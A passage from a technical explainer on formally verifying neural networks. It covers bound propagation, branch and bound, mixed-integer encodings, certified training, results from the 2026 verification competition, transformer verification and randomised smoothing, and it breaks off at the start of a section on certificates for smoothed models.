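Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, but some choices are better than others. Suppose that the running network subtracted its second unit instead of adding it. On the same square, the upper bound would be

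(a/2 + 3) − αb = (½ − α)x₁ + (½ + α)x₂ + 3.

Zhang and colleagues choose α to make the gap between the line and the ReLU as small as possible. Here α = 0 and α = 1 tie, and their rule gives α = 1, which leads to a bound of 9. Any α from 0 to ½ gives 6, the true maximum, so a line that fits one unit most closely doesn't always give the tightest bound on the output.

Newer versions therefore adjust α by following the gradient of the final bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, the tool that won that year, tunes the lines in all layers together. Every intermediate setting gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop the optimisation at any time.

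A verifier needs a sound rule like the two lines above for every kind of operation in a network, and a mistake in one rule can make the whole verifier unsound. Researchers have mostly derived these rules by hand. Gu and colleagues instead use a language model to propose rules and a separate solver to check each one for all possible limits, so soundness doesn't depend on trusting the language model. Their method produced sound rules for some operations that had none in the literature.

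### Branch and bound

Splitting into every combination of signs is hopeless for a large network, since 300 units would give about 10⁹⁰ cases. Branch and bound splits only where the bounds are too loose:

1. Compute an upper bound for the region. If it meets the specification, this region is finished.
2. Otherwise, test a promising input from the region. If it fails, it is a counterexample and the search ends.
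3. If it passes, choose an undecided ReLU and make two cases, one in which it is active and one in which it is inactive.
4. Treat each case as a new region and return to step 1.

The running example needs three final cases instead of four. The bound for the whole square is 9, so the verifier splits on the sign of a. If a is negative, ReLU(a) is 0 and y ≤ b/2 + 3 ≤ 6, so the verifier can finish that case without knowing the sign of b. If a is positive, the bound is a + b/2 + 3, which can still reach 9. Splitting this case on the sign of b gives bounds of 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂, both at most 6.

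In larger networks the saving can be very large, because deciding one unit tightens the limits on later units and often decides them too. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) often found that splitting on about 10% of the units in their aircraft networks decided all the rest. Once every unit in a case is decided, the network is linear there, and a standard method called linear programming finds the exact maximum. The procedure therefore always ends, which makes it complete for ReLU networks.

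A verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the square into three horizontal strips, even interval bounds are enough. In the bottom strip, where x₂ is between −3 and −1, the upper limits of a and b are 2 and 6. They are 4 and 4 in the middle strip, and 6 and 2 in the top strip. The bound on y is 8 in every strip, which just meets the specification.

With N equal strips, the interval bound is 6 + 6/N, which approaches 6 but never reaches it, so this procedure can never prove that y ≤ 6, even though it is true. Splitting on the units proves it in three cases. Input splitting also scales badly with the number of inputs, since halving the range of every value in a small colour image would produce 2³⁰⁷² regions. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT splits the inputs for small problems and the units for larger ReLU networks.

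### Exact encodings

Another approach is to write the whole network as a list of constraints and give it to a general solver. The weighted sums are already linear equations, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and one such variable per ReLU is enough. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an encoding that splits the sum z into a positive part p and a negative part s. With δ equal to 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, the constraints are

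z = p − s, 0 ≤ p ≤ uδ, 0 ≤ s ≤ −l(1 − δ), δ = 0 or 1.

If δ is 1, then s must be 0, so p equals z and z cannot be negative. If δ is 0, then p must be 0 and z cannot be positive. Either way, p = ReLU(z).

For the running example, the solver maximises p₁ + p₂, where x₁ + x₂ = p₁ − s₁ and x₁ − x₂ = p₂ − s₂, with u = 6 and l = −6 for both units. The maximum is 6. Solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The constraints then allow exactly the values of p between ReLU(z) and the line z/2 + 3, so the first answer is 9, the same as the straight-line bound. The solver next fixes one δ at 0 and then at 1, which amounts to branch and bound.

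Tight limits make this encoding easier to solve. With limits of 1,000 and −1,000 instead of 6 and −6, the encoding would still be correct, but the first answer would be 1,003 and the solver would need more computation. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN uses its own linear bounds to set the limits in a mixed-integer program.

Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, instead extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, so that it handles ReLUs directly. It either finds values that meet a list of constraints or proves that none exist. A satisfiability solver, a program for true-or-false logic problems, can keep track of any case splits. The tester asks for a counterexample, so the answer "no solution" is a proof of the specification. Each ReLU gets one variable for its value before the function and one for its value after, and the two may disagree temporarily while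 the solver repairs other violations. For the square from −5 to 5, a simplified search for an input with y ≥ 8.2 could go like this:

1. Start with every variable at 0. Since y is too low, raise the output of the first ReLU to 8.2.
2. That ReLU's input a is still 0, so raise a to 8.2 by setting x₁ to 8.2.
3. Now x₁ is outside the square. Lower it to 5 and raise x₂ to 3.2, which keeps a at 8.2 and makes b equal to 1.8.
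4. The output of the second ReLU is still 0, so raise it to 1.8. Then y is 10, every constraint holds, and (5, 3.2) is a counterexample.

The search needed no case splits. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it several times, and the published experiments set the limit at five. In the square from −3 to 3, repairs can never succeed, so the solver has to show that each case leads to a contradiction.

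A solver can also use a contradiction to avoid work elsewhere in the search. If it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it can undo the last three at once. NeuralSAT, another tool in the competition, builds on a related technique from logic solvers, which record the combination of choices behind each contradiction and never try it again.

### Why the exact problem is hard

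Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but that a fast method for finding solutions in all cases would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. One of these is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

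The proof turns any formula of this kind into a network. In the version by Sälzer and Lange, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. For each input x, the network computes

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½),

which is the distance of x from ½. It reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. For each bracket in the formula, the network subtracts a penalty. The penalty for the second bracket is

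ReLU(1 − (1 − x₀) − x₁ − (1 − x₂)).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 0 if at least one of the three conditions in the bracket is true, and 1 if none is. The network's output is the sum of the four distances minus the three penalties. It can reach 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every penalty is 0, which means the inputs satisfy the formula. In this example, (0, 1, 1, 0) works. A fast method for deciding whether such a network's output can reach a given value would therefore solve 3-SAT.

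Katz and colleagues published an earlier version of this proof, but their method for forcing inputs to be close to 0 or 1 also allowed an input of ½. Sälzer and Lange corrected the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer. It also stays NP-complete when every weight and constant must be either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, so even simple networks can be hard to verify.

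The result means that, unless all these problems turn out to be easy, every sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks will be slow on some of them. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

However, the result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to verify than networks constructed to encode hard logic puzzles. The difficulty depends on the number of undecided units. With 20 undecided units, a verifier has to solve at most about a million linear programs, however large the network is. In a small region, most units are often decided immediately. For example, if x₁ lies between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, both units of the running network are active throughout, and no splitting is necessary. The result also does not rule out fast incomplete methods such as CROWN.

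Solving time also depends heavily on the choice of algorithm. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five after four hours. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

### Training a network to be easy to verify

Developers can also change the network to suit the verifier. In certified training, the training procedure computes bounds on the network's outputs for a region around each training image and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds. Gowal and colleagues use interval bounds to build a set of worst-case logits, with the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. They then minimise

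κ · (error on the ordinary logits) + (1 − κ) · (error on the worst-case logits).

Training begins with κ = 1 and regions of size zero, so at first it is ordinary training. The procedure then gradually lowers κ to ½ and enlarges the regions. The regions must grow slowly because an untrained network's interval bounds are too loose to guide training much.

A variant of the running example shows what this does to a network. Let

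y = ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) + ReLU(x₁ − wx₂),

where w starts at 1. On the square from −3 to 3, the true maximum of y is 6 for every w between 0 and 1, but the interval bound is 6 + 6w. Training on the interval bound would push w down, and at w = ⅓ the bound reaches 8 and proves the specification. The network was safe all along, and it has become easier to verify at the price of responding much less to x₂. Straight-line bounds would have allowed a w of up to ⅔.

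Mao and colleagues found a general condition for networks with two layers of weights and no ReLUs: interval bounds are exact when, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. In the original running network, x₂ reaches y along one positive and one negative path, so the interval bound is loose. For 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the condition typically leaves only 199 of the 10,000 signs in the combined weights free to choose. This restriction helps explain why certified training makes networks less accurate.

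The bounds do become tighter. For handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, Gowal and colleagues could not certify 8.21% of test images using interval bounds alone, and 8.05% using an exact solver with a time limit. But on small versions of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, their network mislabelled 84% of unaltered images, compared with 49% after ordinary training.

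In practice, training with interval bounds has worked better than training with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds require less distortion of the network. Mao and colleagues cite evidence that tighter bounds make the optimisation harder. The best recent methods combine interval bounds with adversarial examples, for instance by computing bounds only for a small part of each region, around a point that an attack has found. The resulting estimate of the worst case is unsound, but this is harmless during training because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

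Gowal and colleagues also describe an alternative to certified training, in which Xiao and others train the network to have fewer undecided ReLUs so that a mixed-integer solver has fewer cases to split.

### From a verified region to a failure probability

The proof for the square from −3 to 3 is correct, but the running network still fails about 3.2 times in 100,000. As in the first section, the proof shows only that the failure probability is at most the chance of drawing an input outside the square, so verifying a larger region gives a better bound.

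The choice of verifier determines how large the region can be. On a square from −r to r, interval bounds give y ≤ 4r, straight-line bounds give y ≤ 3r, and splitting gives the exact maximum, 2r. Setting each of these equal to 8 gives the largest square that each method can verify:

| Method | Largest verified square | Resulting bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −2 to 2 | 8.9% |
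| Straight-line bounds | −2.67 to 2.67 | 1.5% |
| Splitting on both signs | −4 to 4 | 0.013% |

The last bound is about four times the true value of 0.0032%. A tester would need about 24,000 random tests without a failure to get the same bound from the rule of three, and it would hold with only 95% confidence. If the average of x₁ moves from 0 to 2, the proof for the largest square remains valid, but the bound rises to about 2.3%.

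This calculation works because the network has only two inputs and a single square contains nearly all the probability. A proof of local robustness covers a tiny region around one photograph, and a new photograph will almost never fall inside it. Researchers therefore report the share of test images for which they have a proof. Each proof is certain, but using that share to predict what will happen with future images is ordinary statistics and has the same limits as any other test run.

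## What has been proved about real networks, and how large they are

Verifiers can now solve every problem in the best-known benchmark from a real application, the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu belongs to the same family as the system in the section on searching, but it is for unmanned aircraft and advises turns instead of climbs and descents. The original design looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table.

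Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 ReLU units in six layers and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

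Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex for these networks and wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Two of them are:

- If the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.
- If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

In 2017, Reluplex proved the first property for 41 of the 45 networks, in an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. The second property concerns a single network, and its proof took more than five hours. The slowest proof of any property took about 50 hours.

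The annual verification competition uses these networks as a benchmark, with 186 combinations of network and property and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 in 2026, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The network therefore violates the property in about a quarter of the combinations. PyRAT proved the first property for each of the 45 networks in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, not counting start-up time. This is several thousand times faster than Reluplex, though faster hardware explains part of the gain.

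### From one piece of advice to a whole flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series. Closed-loop verification also includes how the aircraft moves after the network advises a turn, because the new positions become the network's next inputs.

Bak and Tran (2022) carried out such an analysis in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to see whether the aircraft could reach one from a safe start. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line, all of which favour the system. They still found encounters in which the original networks let the two aircraft collide. The result applies to the compressed early prototype, not to the finished system, but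 it shows that proofs about single pieces of advice do not guarantee a safe flight.

Some newer benchmarks include the controlled system's motion in the network. In one, a controller steers a simplified drone, and a second small network approximates how the drone moves. The property to prove is that a quantity resembling energy keeps falling, so that the drone stabilizes. The two best tools resolved all 80 questions, 68 of them with proofs. These proofs apply to the approximate motion and don't cover any difference between the second network and a real drone.

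Another benchmark tests whether a safety condition holds in every state within fixed limits, a much broader claim than robustness around one input. The best tools settled all 12 questions and found counterexamples for six. The systems tested have only two to six inputs, so a verifier can divide up the whole input space.

### The 2026 competition

Each competition question is a verification problem with a time limit. The tools run on cloud computers of equal cost. Because the organisers scale every benchmark so that its best tool gets 100 points, a benchmark with 12 questions counts as much as one with 1,080. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions. The table shows seven of the 13 tools.

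| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Questions settled | Wrong or invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 489 | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools. Its only wrong answer in 2026 came in a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, a kind of test that a later section covers.

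SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs projected gradient descent and then computes straight-line bounds, without splitting into cases. This was enough to settle 46% of the competition's questions. It settled half of the ACAS Xu questions, where splitting matters more.

The best tools solved small instances despite the worst-case hardness described in the previous section. One benchmark converts 100 random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables each, into ReLU networks. Four tools settled all of them, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

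#### Wrong answers

For most questions, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. The organisers check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that claimed a proof for the same question loses points. A tool also loses points if its counterexample is missing or fails the check, so a "wrong answer" is not always a false proof. Agate's developer attributes much of its poor result to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

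The organisers have no comparable check for proofs, so an unsound tool can earn points. SobolBox samples the input region, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a proof if none of the outputs it finds breaks the specification. Its developer describes these results as unsound. The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and recorded only two wrong answers. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so the error counts in the table may be too low. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require every tool to output its proof.

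#### Rounding

Verification theory usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so two programs can compute slightly different outputs for the same network and input. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, the output of the running example network never exceeds 6 on the square from −3 to 3, and a verifier can correctly prove this. But if the rules accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside the square, x₁ = 3.0001 gives an output of 6.0002 and counts as a counterexample.

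Since 2026, a counterexample has to lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers compute its output with one fixed version of the software. If that output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, and tools that proved the specification lose none. For example, if the specification is that y must not exceed 6.00005, a tool that wrongly reports (3, 0), where y is 6, as a counterexample gets full points, and so does a tool that proves the specification. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and note that borderline cases can still depend on details of the computation.

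#### A verifier written by an AI system

Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the work of an AI system. Bak and his colleague Doug Wehbe created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines many of the methods from the previous section, including bound propagation, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound. An older tool from the same university group, nnenum, came eleventh.

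No competitor refuted any of Vibecheck's 1,947 claimed proofs. This is good evidence that gross errors are rare, but it comes from testing, and the competition would not expose a bug that produces false proofs only where no other tool finds the counterexample. The same limitation applies to verifiers written by people, which strengthens the case for proofs that a separate program can check.

### What a network's size means

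The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and constants), about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The tools tried to prove 18 properties of it, each being that the network keeps its label for one particular image when certain pixels change slightly. The changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values at once. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties, and three other tools proved 15 or 16.

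Like any proofs of local robustness, these 18 do not cover other photographs. They were feasible because the difficulty of a proof depends mainly on the number of undecided units, and a slight change to one pixel leaves few units undecided even in a huge network. The table shows that network size is a poor predictor of difficulty.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that can vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
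|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Road sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The last column includes questions settled by a counterexample, so it does not measure how often a network is safe. For the road signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples, and no tool produced a proof. The questions are also not a random sample, because the CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks exclude images for which simple bounds already gave a proof.

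### The price of provability

Certified training has improved since the early results in the previous section. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method and used α,β-CROWN to check each on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The networks come in two sizes with the same basic design, and the wide version has more units per layer. Changes to the images are given as fractions of the full colour scale, so 8/255 means that every colour value may move by up to 8 steps out of 255.

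| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

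Networks with ordinary training correctly classify more than 95% of images in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The standard network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 correctly classifies 57.19%, and only 35.49% come with a proof that no change of that size will alter the answer.

A stronger verifier would not help this network much. The network classifies about 21.7% of the images correctly but without a proof, and the verifier timed out on only 1.34%. If every check that finished gave a definite answer, at least 20% of the images are classified correctly but have a real counterexample within the permitted change, and fixing those requires better training.

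The verifier matters more for the smaller change of 2/255. Because some checks were left unsettled, the wide network is robust on somewhere between 60.28% and 74.61% of images, and the standard network on between 66.04% and 72.62%. These ranges overlap, so they do not show which network is more robust.

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a bottleneck, because better training is of limited value if the resulting guarantees take too much computing to prove. For the competition, he selected 60 of the 60,000 checks, including many slow ones and 18 that had timed out. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN settled 38, and no other tool settled more than 33.

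### Why attention loosens the bounds

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks of similar size. Their distinctive part is attention, which lets each token draw information from others. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To score how much token A should draw from token B, it multiplies the entries of A's query by the matching entries of B's key and adds up the products. It then uses exponentials to turn A's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values.

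In a ReLU network, a verifier only has to multiply uncertain numbers by fixed weights. In attention, it has to multiply uncertain numbers by each other. Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k can each be anywhere between −1 and 1. A flat upper bound on their product is

qk ≤ q − k + 1.

The upper bound q − k + 1 on the product qk is exact at q = 1, k = 1, but at q = 1, k = −1 it gives 3 when the product is −1. Swapping q and k gives the bound k − q + 1, which is exact at q = 1, k = −1 but gives 3 at q = −1, k = 1, where the product is again −1.

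The errors add up over many products, and the exponentials magnify them. If each of 64 products can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, their sum can lie anywhere between −64 and 64. Transformers usually divide this sum by the square root of the number of products, here 8, so the resulting score can range from −8 to 8. The exponential of the score can then vary by a factor of about 9 million, so the verifier can determine almost nothing about which tokens matter. It then carries these loose bounds into the next layer.

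Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the bound on each product by mixing the two planes:

qk ≤ (1 − α)(q − k + 1) + α(k − q + 1), for any α between 0 and 1.

With α = ½, the bound in the example is 1 everywhere. Every α gives a sound bound, so their method adjusts α for each product by following the gradient of the final bound, much as newer versions of CROWN do for each ReLU.

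They tested it on ten small transformers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. Eight had one, two, three or six layers and a width of 512. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. They searched for the largest ε for which they could prove that the verdict stays the same when one word's embedding (the list of numbers representing it) changes by a total of at most ε.

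At six layers, the proved ε was up to 3.6 times as large as with the older method, which always uses the first plane. For the six-layer models on film reviews, the more precise method averaged 974 seconds per task on two graphics processors, about 85 times as long as the older method's 11 seconds. The one-layer models took about 6 seconds.

These proofs cover a continuous region around a word's embedding, but users can only type actual words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region may contain few embeddings of meaningful words. A proof for a larger ε shows that the verifier has improved, but not how many rewordings the proof covers.

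### Proofs for images and sentences

The vision transformers in the competition are also small, with two or three layers, and reach about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their designers simplified one of the standard operations to make verification easier. The property to be proved is that no change of up to 1/255 in each colour value alters the label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images, with a limit of 100 seconds per image, and Vibecheck proved it for 111.

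Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200. The claim may be correct, but it needs independent confirmation. The competition was unlikely to expose a mistake, because the designers had removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. ACT also gave ten wrong or invalid answers on other benchmarks.

The benchmark of sentence classifiers comes closer to testing meaningful changes in text. One of its two networks recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. The designers produced variants of each sentence, including misspellings and paraphrases, and used a language model to convert every version into 30 numbers. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the required answer at every point in the smallest box containing all versions of a sentence.

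The best tools settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Each proof covers every point in the box, including the tested rewordings, but a new paraphrase could fall outside it. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence. The proofs apply only to the small classifier, which has 128 hidden units, and not to the much larger language model that produces the numbers it takes as input.

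### Every prompt up to a given length

Ideally, a guarantee about a language model would cover prompts instead of boxes of numbers. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ prompts of n tokens. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens give about 2.5 billion two-token prompts and 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts. Checking all the five-token prompts at a billion per second would take about 10 million years.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier cannot avoid this count if it has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. To avoid it, a verifier has to use the model's internal structure, as Dijkstra argued for his multiplier, or check only a set of prompts that has a simple description.

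One proposal is to translate the transformer into a weighted automaton, a simple machine for which many methods of analysis already exist. The automaton has a fixed number of states, and each token moves weight between them. The translation starts from a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each cell contains the model's output on that beginning followed by that continuation. If a few rows are enough to reconstruct all the others, an automaton with few states can reproduce the model exactly up to a chosen length.

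The number of table cells to fill in also grows exponentially. With GPT-2's vocabulary, beginnings and continuations of at most two tokens already require about 6 × 10¹⁸ cells. The theory covers a single-layer transformer, and Agarwal and colleagues have not yet applied it to a real one.

If prompts can be arbitrarily long, no algorithm can answer every verification question about transformers. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what transformers can compute. Its programs count how often a condition has held so far in the input. For example, a program can check whether brackets balance by counting the opening and closing ones. It records a violation whenever the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones, and accepts the input if there are no violations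 and the two counts are equal at the end.

Proofs about such a program can cover inputs of every length by induction. The number of violations never decreases, so once it is above zero, the program rejects every continuation. Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP into a language with existing automatic proof tools. Learning a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds for each of their test problems. But the proof covers only the program, and extending it to a trained transformer would require also proving that the two always give the same output. Their method does not extract programs from trained transformers.

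### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) start from trained transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what it computes. The transformers have one layer and a vocabulary of 64 numbers, and their task is to output the largest number in a short list.

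Running the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) lists of four numbers gives its exact accuracy. This proof is valid but long, and each extra number in the list makes it 64 times longer. Studying the weights showed that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most. A proof can then group lists that share a few features, such as their largest number, and bound the worst case for each group. If three numbers are enough to describe a group, there are 64³ groups, or about 262,000.

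They prove a lower limit on accuracy over all lists. When every list is equally likely, this gives an upper limit on the failure probability without any sampling. They tried 102 ways of constructing the proof on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave tighter limits.

The main obstacle is the part of the weights that no explanation covers. The proof must allow for the worst case in this part at every step, and these allowances add up. They can weaken the result considerably even for a one-layer model with a known task. Researchers have no comparably complete explanation of a large language model.

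### Bounding the replies to one prompt

Proofs about full-sized language models are possible if they cover only a single prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a method for computing guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's reply obeys a given rule. The method only handles rules that stay broken once a reply breaks them, such as never including a certain email address.

The method builds a tree of partial replies, using the exact probability the model assigns to each next token, and extends selected branches. Suppose finished replies that obey the rule account for 93% of the probability, and replies that have already broken it account for 1%. The other 6% belongs to unfinished replies that could still obey or break the rule. The failure probability for this prompt must then be between 1% and 7%, and extending more branches narrows the range.

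This is a sound limit on the elicitation probability, which the sampling methods in earlier sections could only estimate. It works best when a few replies account for most of the probability. To prove that the failure probability is below one in a million, the method must reduce the unfinished share to less than a millionth. This is impractical for long replies. Even if the most likely token always has a probability of 90%, the most likely 100-token reply has a probability of only about 3 in 100,000, so the tree would need an enormous number of branches. The result also applies only to one exact prompt, so a reworded request needs a new calculation.

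## Guarantees obtained by random sampling

A tester can get guarantees for much larger models by accepting a small, known chance that the guarantee is false. The rule of three, for example, gives a guarantee that has at most a 5% chance of being false. The 5% is a limit on the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample, not on how often the model fails.

A proof, such as the one that the example network's output never exceeds 8 when both inputs are between −4 and 4, does not depend on chance. An estimate, such as the 3.2 failures in 100,000 from importance sampling, could be too high or too low.

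A sampled estimate can fall below a limit even when the true probability exceeds it. Mangal and colleagues propose checking whether a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs with probability at least 1 − ε. Their algorithm computes regions that contain every violation, samples inside them to estimate the total probability of a violation, and approves the network if the estimate is at most ε. If the estimate is too low by chance, the algorithm can approve a network whose true violation probability exceeds ε, and it does not limit how often this happens. To do so, it would need to compare ε with an upper confidence limit instead of the estimate.

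### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation proves local robustness by working through a network's layers. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it works for networks of any size. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, whose answer is the label that the original gives most often when random noise is added to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify an image as follows:

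1. Make 100 noisy copies by adding to every pixel value an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Note the most common label.
2. Make n new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how many get that label. Using new copies prevents a lucky win in the first batch from inflating the count.
3. From the count, compute p, a lower limit on the label's share of all possible noisy copies, with 99.9% confidence.
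4. If p is above ½, certify the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the probability below it. It is 0 for p = 50%, 1 for 84% and 2 for 97.7%. The guarantee is that no change shorter than the certified radius R alters the smoothed classifier's label. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could move one value across the whole range, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

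### Why it works

Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The worst case is a network designed by an opponent whose only constraint is to give the original label to a share p of the original cloud. The opponent can mislabel the remaining 1 − p, and wants those points to be as common as possible in the moved cloud. How much more common a point becomes depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ, so the opponent should mislabel everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image.

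After the move, the original label's share under this worst network is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

where |δ| is the length of the change and Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. This stays above ½ until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, which happens when |δ| = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Any other network with the same p does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

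We can turn the network in the running example into a classifier by labeling each input "safe" when y is at most 8 and "failure" otherwise. With σ = 1, the noisy copies of the point (0, 0) follow the same bell curve as the inputs, so 3.2 in 100,000 are failures. The formula then gives a radius of almost exactly 4, the true distance to the nearest failure, because the nearby boundary, x₁ = 4, is flat. A tester who doesn't know the true share of failures and sees 3 among 100,000 copies can certify a radius of about 3.65.

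### More agreement requires more samples

Suppose that σ = 0.5 and all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label. The calculation behind the rule of three, with 0.001 in place of 0.05, gives a lower limit on the label's share of

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.999931,

and the certified radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.91. No count can be better than total agreement, so this is the most that 100,000 copies can certify. The same ceiling applies to a network that gives every image the same label, although no change could ever alter its answer.

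| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower limit on the share | Certified radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 |

A radius of 2 would require about 218,000 copies that all get the same label. Disagreement reduces the radius more than a shortage of samples does. If 1% of the 100,000 copies get a different label, the radius falls to about 1.15.

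### A certificate for the smoothed model

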